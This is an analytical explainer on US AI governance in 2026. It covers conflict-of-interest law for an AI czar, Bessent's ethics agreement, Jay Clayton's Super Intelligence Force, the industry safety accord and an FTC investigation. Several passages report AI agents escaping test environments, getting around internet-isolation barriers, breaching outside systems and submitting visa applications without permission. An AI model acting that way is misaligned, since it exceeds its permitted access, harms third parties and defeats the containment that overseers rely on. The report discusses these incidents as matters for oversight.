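- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, was the first employee of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and has a degree in public policy. He had also promoted a scheme that places staff from companies such as Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI in temporary government jobs, according to NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026).
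- Sriram Krishnan had continued Sacks's agenda inside the White House until June, so he knew the policy and the officials. Before that he spent four years as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*, a profile by a group critical of corporate influence in government.
- Chamath Palihapitiya founded the investment firm Social Capital and was once a senior leader at Facebook. He co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, which had given him practice at explaining technology to a general audience.
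- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had helped to manage the government's response to the release of Mythos.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, had led the administration's public fight with Amodei. Curi thought he would be an easy fit if Trump put the AI Force in the Pentagon.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was also reported as a candidate two days later. He would have brought continuity, since he had advised Trump on technology for years and already ran the White House science office.

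Curi's list left out both Bessent and Clayton, but Kupor and Michael later joined the leadership of Clayton's task force. The list was therefore a better guide to who would work on AI policy than to who would be in charge of it.

A Silicon Valley spokesman might not have done much good. Trump's problem was with voters, most of whom opposed new data centers, and they might discount praise of AI from someone who had grown rich by investing in technology. Many of the people who best fitted the description also had a legal problem, because they still owned stakes in companies the czar would have to deal with.

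### What the conflict-of-interest law forbids

The conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that a venture capitalist owns $5 million of shares in an AI laboratory and becomes czar. The Commerce Department is considering export controls on the laboratory's newest model, and the czar wants to advise the president against them. The advice would break the law if it met all of these conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) explains:

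- The adviser is an officer or employee of the executive branch, whether permanent or, like Sacks, temporary. The law does not cover the president or vice-president.
- The adviser takes part "personally and substantially", which means playing a direct and active role that has some significance for the outcome. Recommendations and advice count, so it makes no difference that a czar cannot sign an export control.
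- The subject is a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. Controls on one laboratory's model clearly qualify.
- The adviser knows of a financial interest in the matter. Shares that belong to a spouse, a minor child or a business partner count as the adviser's own, and so do the interests of a company with which the adviser is negotiating for a future job.
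- The decision would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. Export controls would cut the laboratory's sales and probably the value of the shares.

The penalties include fines of up to $50,000 for each violation and up to five years in prison.

Officials do not have to withdraw from broad policy that affects a large and varied group. The czar in the example could give speeches about the benefits of AI, or argue for building more power stations, without selling any assets. Working on a safety rule for the most capable models would be riskier, because only a handful of companies make them and ethics lawyers could well treat those companies as an identifiable class. The law would therefore have been a much smaller obstacle for a czar who was only a spokesman than for one who helped decide how the government treated particular laboratories.

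### Recusal, waiver or sale

The czar could handle the conflict by recusal, staying out of every matter that affects the laboratory. Staff would have to check papers and meetings in advance and pass the relevant ones to someone else. Recusal works well for an official whose investments rarely come up, but an AI czar with shares in a leading laboratory would have to sit out some of the most important decisions in the job.

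A waiver would allow the czar to keep the shares and still take part. The czar would first have to disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for the appointment. Before the czar did any work on the matter, that official would have to decide in writing that the interest was "not so substantial" that it was likely to affect the czar's integrity. That would be difficult to conclude about a $5 million stake in a company the czar is supposed to watch, though somewhat easier if the czar had a fortune of several billion dollars.

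A president who badly wants a particular person may accept a generous reading of that test. Sacks sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but public documents showed that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks's case suggests that investments were less of an obstacle for outsiders than the wording of the law implies. But another appointment on the same terms would have drawn the same criticism while Trump was trying to improve AI's reputation.

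Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but it can be expensive. If the investor in the example had paid $500,000 for them, a sale would produce a gain of $4.5 million and, at a 20% rate, a tax bill of $900,000. An official can postpone the tax by obtaining a certificate of divestiture before the sale and putting the proceeds into permitted investments, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* explains. Special government employees are not eligible under the tax code, so someone who came in on Sacks's terms would have had to pay at once.

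### Why serving officials had an advantage

Curi wrote that these difficulties might lead Trump to choose an insider, perhaps someone who kept another job in the administration. Kupor, Cairncross, Michael and Kratsios were all serving officials. Senior officials who have been confirmed have usually listed their assets, agreed with ethics lawyers on what to sell, and sold most of it. A new recruit with a large portfolio might have needed months to do the same, and Trump had promised a czar soon.

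The advantage was real but limited, as Kupor's finances show. Kupor planned to keep passive stakes in nearly 40 Andreessen Horowitz funds when Trump nominated him to the personnel office, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 June 2026 he sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in the trading platform Robinhood, and at least $3 million in Okta, which makes identity-verification software. His spokesperson told NOTUS that the ethics office had not suggested that he sell either holding, because the personnel office had no financial relationship with the companies.

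That reasoning applied to the job Kupor had. Whether an investment creates a conflict depends on the owner's duties, so shares that are harmless for a personnel director may be a serious problem for an AI czar. Ethics lawyers would have had to review his holdings again, including the venture funds' investments, though they would already have had a file on him.

People at Anthropic and OpenAI were in the worst position. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Curi reported that Anthropic hoped to list as soon as November, while OpenAI had signalled that it would wait until the following year. An employee who became czar in October would probably have had to sell their shares just before a public offering that could greatly increase the shares' value. Shares in private companies are also hard to sell quickly, since they have no open market and the company often restricts who may buy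 them.

Keeping the shares would have been no easier. A czar who stayed out of everything that affected Anthropic or OpenAI would have had little left to do, and most ethics lawyers would consider an employee's stake in either company substantial. The question was mostly theoretical for Anthropic's staff, because the administration was still in a dispute with the company and was unlikely to want one of them.

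### Bessent's own ethics agreement

The law applies to cabinet members too. Vetter (2025), a Treasury ethics official, sent the Office of Government Ethics the agreement Bessent signed on 9 January 2025, before his confirmation, and three later amendments. Bessent promised to give up his share of Key Square Group, his hedge fund firm, and sell 25 other holdings within 90 days of confirmation, and to withdraw from three more funds by September. These investments included a bitcoin fund, currency positions, options on the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index and farmland. None of the leading AI laboratories appears on the list.

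Bessent missed the 28 April deadline. On 11 August Christopher (2025), the ethics office's deputy director for compliance, told the Senate Finance Committee that Bessent had "failed to timely comply" with parts of the agreement. In a second letter two days later, Christopher relayed the Treasury's explanation that the remaining assets were hard to sell and that most had restrictions on who could buy them. Bessent now promised to finish by 15 December. Treasury officials said that he had stayed out of matters affecting those assets and that his front office had a memorandum for identifying such matters.

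By then Bessent said he had sold 96% of what he had agreed to sell, according to Banking Dive. Much of the rest was soybean and corn land in North Dakota worth as much as $25 million, which was awkward to own while he was helping to run Trump's tariff policy. In December he told CBS that he had just disposed of it. His last amendment provided for a sale in exchange for a promissory note, the buyer's written promise to pay later. Bessent has to stay out of matters that would affect the buyer's ability to pay until the note is paid in full.

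In his final *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, Bessent stated that he had completed all the required sales and had not received a waiver under section 208. The required sales did not include three private investments for which he had found no buyer, because one of the amendments had let him keep them. Two were in a sparkling-water company and a drug developer, and the third was in a private equity fund whose holdings he did not know.

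Bessent was more than seven months late, and the ethics office had to report him to the Senate. But in September 2026 he was still much better placed to become czar than an active technology investor would have been. He would have needed a fresh review, because Vetter had approved his three remaining investments partly because such companies were unlikely to come before a Treasury secretary. The private equity fund might have held AI companies, but Bessent could not break the law through an interest he did not know about.

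This weakens the argument for a Silicon Valley spokesman. The people with the most invested in the industry best fitted Curi's description, but they would also have had the most to sell or explain. Kratsios and Cairncross might have avoided the problem, but neither had Palihapitiya's or Kupor's standing among investors.

### Whether the Treasury could spare him

Trump's message of 25 September gave Bessent's performance at the Treasury as a reason to keep him there. That argument is more persuasive if it rests on how hard he would be to replace, not only on how much time he has. Several people could plausibly have coordinated AI policy, but few could have taken over economic talks with China days before a summit, or reassured buyers of American government debt, as effectively as the person already doing it.

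Besides running the Treasury and working on AI, he had taken on a good deal else:

- February 2025: he ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, for about a week.
- February to April 2025: he negotiated with Ukraine over access to its minerals, and the two governments signed an agreement on 30 April.
- April 2025: Trump nominated him on the 7th as the US governor of the International Monetary Fund and three international development banks.
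- From May 2025: he and Jamieson Greer led trade talks with China, beginning in Geneva.
- August 2025: he became acting head of the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency.
- Autumn 2025: he led the search for the next chair of the Federal Reserve.

The News International cited three of these assignments without dates: the trade overhaul, the Ukrainian minerals and the consumer bureau. The bureau job and the minerals negotiation had ended well over a year earlier, though a reader could easily have taken them for current work. The assignments are better evidence of Trump's habit of giving Bessent extra work. Supporters of his appointment as czar could argue that he had coped with the extra work, and opponents could argue that Trump should stop adding to it.

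### The Federal Reserve precedent

Trump gave the same explanation in August 2025 for not sending Bessent to the Federal Reserve, and told CNBC that he had asked Bessent about the job the night before. It is therefore easy to believe that Bessent did not want to be AI czar. The chair of the Federal Reserve has a four-year term and great power over the economy, and a czar has neither, so someone who would not leave the Treasury to be chair had little reason to want to be czar.

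However, Trump could have made Bessent czar and kept him at the Treasury, whereas Bessent could not have led the Federal Reserve and the Treasury together, because Congress removed the Treasury secretary from the central bank's board in 1935 to make it more independent. The precedent supports Trump's claim about what Bessent wanted, but it is little evidence that making him czar would have meant losing him as Treasury secretary.

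### Clayton kept his other job

Trump's eventual choice of Clayton makes it harder to argue that Bessent was too busy for the job. Lotz and Curi's sources expected Clayton to take the AI role while staying on as director of national intelligence, and he did. The director is the president's main intelligence adviser and oversees a community of 18 agencies, and Clayton had held the post for less than three months. If he could also be czar, a heavy workload alone was not enough to rule Bessent out.

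A defender of Trump's decision could answer that the intelligence job overlaps more with AI policy than Bessent's job does. Clayton had called AI "a national security issue", and as director he would already receive a good part of the information he needed about foreign models and AI-enabled attacks. He was also too new to have long negotiations that depended on him personally, whereas Bessent had been dealing with He Lifeng for more than a year. This is a reasonable answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that a czar could not have another large job. The case against Bessent would then depend on his particular duties and how much the czar role would add to them.

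The job would have added less to Bessent's workload than to most candidates', since he was already doing part of it. After being ruled out, he continued to lead the AI discussions with China through the Shenzhen summit in November. The decision mainly spared him the domestic side of the job, such as settling disputes between departments and defending the government's policy to a public that disliked much of what the industry was building.

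## What the post became under Jay Clayton

Trump changed the post after David Sacks left it. Sacks was a lone adviser known informally as the AI czar. Clayton chairs a task force, shares its leadership with three other officials and remains director of national intelligence.

Clayton is a lawyer who spent much of his career at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, from 2017 to 2020, and in 2025 became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Like Bessent, he was not the Silicon Valley spokesman that Curi's sources had expected. But he had led two offices that investigate companies and take them to court, which prepared him better than Bessent for the search for wrongdoing that Trump had described on 19 September.

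### The task force and its members

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October. He wrote that it would coordinate the government's work on AI so that the country "continues to lead the World", and would protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists four leaders:

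- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force and Michael is a vice chair, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. NPR and other outlets call Clayton the AI czar, a title that now refers to the chair of a committee.

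*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the defense secretary and Sacks. Bessent is not one of the four people running the task force. He probably has his seat because of his office, as do the vice president and the defense secretary, though Sacks's presence shows that Trump did not choose members by rank alone.

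Three of the four leaders are junior to the vice president and cabinet secretaries in the group and cannot give them orders. Michael, for example, helps to lead a group that includes his own boss, the defense secretary. If the Treasury and the Pentagon disagree, Clayton has to persuade them or take the dispute to Wiles or Trump, much as Sacks would have done.

According to Fortune, Trump said the task force would deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include foreign governments, which fits with Bessent keeping the talks with China.

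### The accord with the companies

Trump presented the task force as building on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six AI companies had signed five days earlier. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text before a White House lunch on 29 September.

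The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was something "the whole industry could come to", so starting without two of the largest technology companies was a setback.

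The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models, the most capable ones available:

- Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems or enter them in unintended ways.
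- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm examines them and the board's audit committee oversees the process. Clayton knows that system well from his time at the Securities and Exchange Commission. American law requires it for publicly traded companies, and the commission can punish those that neglect it. The AI accord copies this structure, but no law requires it, and it has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding".

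Under the accord, if an AI agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network, the laboratory's controls should detect this, its internal team and outside auditor should find out why the test environment failed, and its board should make sure the laboratory fixes the environment. The reports stop at the board, and the accord gives the government no right to be told about the escape.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of these practices in place. The practices had not always worked. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had got around a barrier meant to isolate it from the internet. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems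 without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Outside audits could still help, because an auditor may notice a weak barrier that its builders missed, but little in the accord would have been new to the companies' safety teams.

Sacks and Amodei read the accord in opposite ways. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the accord as "mission accomplished". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text gives Amodei some support, because it says that putting the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. However, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and did not promise any such law.

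### The order on "Super Intelligence"

On the same day as the lunch, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which explains the task force's name. It directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. It also directs agencies not to acknowledge the older term.

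For now, the order changes the term but not its legal meaning. "Super Intelligence" has the same definition as artificial intelligence in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. This very broad definition would include the software a bank uses to flag suspicious card payments, so the term for such software in federal correspondence is now "super intelligence."

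The task force's name therefore describes its work poorly. Taken literally, the definition would make it responsible for a large share of the software in the American economy, but its early work concerned frontier models and the companies that make them. The change also creates extra work for organisations whose policies and contracts use the old term, which Dickey calls a "terminology challenge" in *AI by any other name?*.

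Another part of the order could have more legal effect. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to send Congress proposed wording for an updated definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, and Open Magazine. Counting from 29 September, the deadline is 28 November. The proposal has no effect until Congress passes it, but a new definition could change the reach of every statute that relies on the present one. A narrower definition might exclude the bank's software from rules that now cover it.

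### A report in 120 days

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027 counting from that meeting, but would end on 1 February counting from Trump's announcement.

By the end of the period, the task force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). He described this limit before the task force had held its first official meeting, so its report is unlikely to recommend a strict licensing system.

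At the October meeting the task force also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover three areas:

- Cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids.
- Biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps chemists to design medicines might also help someone to design a poison.
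- "Model control and accountability", which presumably means keeping models within their instructions and settling who is responsible when that fails.

The first two areas are mainly about people who use AI to attack others. The third covers incidents like those the companies had been disclosing, in which a model did something its developers had not intended. Trump's task force gave this subject its own heading less than a month after he had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

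The council is an awkward choice to write the study, because Sacks co-chairs it with Kratsios and also sits on the task force. He will help oversee the study and then help decide what to do with it. Most of the council members whom Trump appointed in March 2026 are technology executives and investors, including Zuckerberg and Huang, so two signatories of the accord may help judge the risks of their own industry. The task force could have obtained a more independent view from, for example, the National Academies, which Congress chartered to advise the government on science.

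Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. This gives Cairncross a defined domestic role, while Bessent, who had clashed with him over the response to Claude Mythos, handles the diplomacy. Their duties are now more separate than they were in the spring, whether or not Clayton intended that.

### Promoter or overseer

Much of the evidence suggests that Trump wanted someone to promote AI. His announcement put American leadership first, and Clayton promised to prevent overregulation. On the day of the lunch, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The White House had already rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial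 Intelligence Innovation and Security*, though it also said that advanced AI raised new national security considerations. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan, who cites a Bloomberg story that relied on a White House account.

Yet in the same week the task force's four leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would "not be tolerated". According to Stan, the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

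This is oversight in a fairly ordinary sense. Under the accord, bad news went to a company's board, and the task force now wanted the government to be told too. It also wanted to be told quickly and to judge whether the company had done enough in response, which goes well beyond what the companies had signed on 29 September.

The warning has weaknesses. The leaders threatened companies over delays before Michael had finished building the reporting system. Companies also need to know what counts as an incident and how long they have to report it. Without those rules, a cautious laboratory might report every failed jailbreak while a less careful one waited until it was certain that something serious had happened. The phrase "will not be tolerated" also means little until the government says what it will do to a company that doesn't report.

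A promoter could also want all of this, because most voters opposed new data centers and a serious accident would make AI harder to defend. Huang made the argument at the lunch when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, the task force watches the companies to protect the industry's reputation, and the two readings are compatible.

That works unless the two aims conflict, as they do when a laboratory wants to release a profitable model that officials have doubts about, or when publishing the details of an incident would embarrass a company the president admires. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and critics argued that it was lax about safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency.

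The task force's conduct in October suggests that it will act as a promoter, but one that takes action against individual companies after something goes wrong. That is more than Trump's talk of self-policing implied, but a regulator would normally also set conditions for companies to meet beforehand, and the task force had not started on any. This could change if its report finds that the federal government is responsible for checking dangerous models before release. Clayton's promise to avoid overregulation would then be much harder to interpret as a promise to leave the companies alone.

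### The powers its members bring

The task force has "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot fine a laboratory, demand its records or stop it from releasing a model. Its members have considerable powers in their own agencies, however:

- Clayton sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and can ask them to study foreign models or AI-enabled attacks. Rules on privacy restrict what those agencies may collect about Americans, including American companies, so he may find it easier to learn about a laboratory in Beijing than about one in San Francisco.
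- Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sworn answers, and take companies to court.
- Michael has a say in the technology the Pentagon develops and buys. The department's decision to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk shows how much damage a large customer can do, though the defense secretary has the final word on such matters.
- Kupor has no authority over AI companies, but he can help to find staff for a body without a payroll. If he drew on the scheme that places technology workers in temporary government jobs, some of the people watching the laboratories might have come from them.
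- Bessent can impose sanctions on foreign companies and criminals, which would be useful against someone who attacked American banks with AI.

A skilled chair could achieve a lot with this combination, because a laboratory will probably respond when the people asking for its cooperation include the head of the FTC and a senior Pentagon official.

But Congress chose the purpose of each power, and the task force cannot change it. If a laboratory waited three weeks to report that one of its AI agents had broken into a hospital's computers, Clayton could not penalize it for the delay. Ferguson could act only if the company had broken a law that the FTC enforces, and the Pentagon could cancel a contract only if the company had one. If an agency punished the company mainly because the task force was annoyed, a court might strike down the decision for relying on reasons the agency's statute does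 not allow.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used export controls against Anthropic in June, is not one of the task force's four leaders, so Clayton would have to persuade him to use those controls again.

### Ferguson's investigation

Ferguson's position is the clearest example of how these powers might both help and hinder the task force. Before Trump named him, he had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation concerns AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. On 4 October Stan reported that formal demands were likely within weeks. Ferguson had also been in the room when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord.

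The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. It does not mention escaped agents, but lawyers could try to fit an escape under either word. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Careless testing that let an agent steal customers' data from another company might qualify. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads customers about something that matters to them, for example by falsely claiming that its tests are isolated from the internet.

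The second route could give the accord some legal force. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then does not arrange any may have deceived its customers, even though the promise was voluntary. But deception would be hard to prove. The accord has no timetable, so a company could say it still intended to appoint an auditor, and the FTC would need to show that customers had relied on the promise or were likely to.

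Unlike the companies, METR may be more useful to the investigation as a witness than as a target, because the commission generally cannot bring such cases against a genuine non-profit but can demand evidence from one. The inquiry could still discourage other outside evaluators, on whom the accord depends for its third layer of control. A small research group might hesitate to test a dangerous model if the work could lead to a demand from the FTC and a large legal bill.

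Stan objects that Ferguson is investigating two of the companies the task force is supposed to coordinate with. The conflict-of-interest law does not cover this, because the conflict is between two public duties and does not involve Ferguson's money. The practical worry is that companies would be less candid with the task force. If an OpenAI engineer finds that an agent has escaped, the task force wants to hear about it immediately and in detail. But OpenAI's lawyers would point out that one of the report's recipients is building a possible case against the company. They would want to check every sentence first, so the government would get a later and vaguer warning.

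Aviation addresses this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not use the reports for enforcement except in cases such as crimes and accidents. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators lose some cases this way but learn about many more hazards. Michael could design the AI system similarly, with a rule that keeps reports away from Ferguson's investigators.

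Another worry is fairness. A company might agree to a "voluntary" request from the task force because it feared harsher treatment from the FTC, or Ferguson might go easy on a company whose cooperation Trump wanted to announce. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the White House, but Trump has claimed authority over it since 2025. In any case, Ferguson answers to Trump and Wiles as a leader of the task force.

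Ferguson could stay out of the task force's discussions of OpenAI and Anthropic and still help with the rest of its work, and Clayton could send him any case that seemed to involve a broken law. Defenders of the arrangement can fairly reply that a task force with no powers needs at least one leader the companies have reason to fear, and that Ferguson will understand the incidents better for having investigated them. But neither point requires him to be present when the task force discusses those two companies.

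### The position in early December

By 5 December 2026, the task force had used 51 of its 120 days, and its report was ten weeks away. Kratsios's deadline for proposing a new legal definition had passed a week earlier.

The incident channel with China that Bessent had announced made Michael's reporting system more important, because American officials cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent until the laboratory responsible tells them. If the companies delay their reports because they fear Ferguson, the warning to China will also be delayed.
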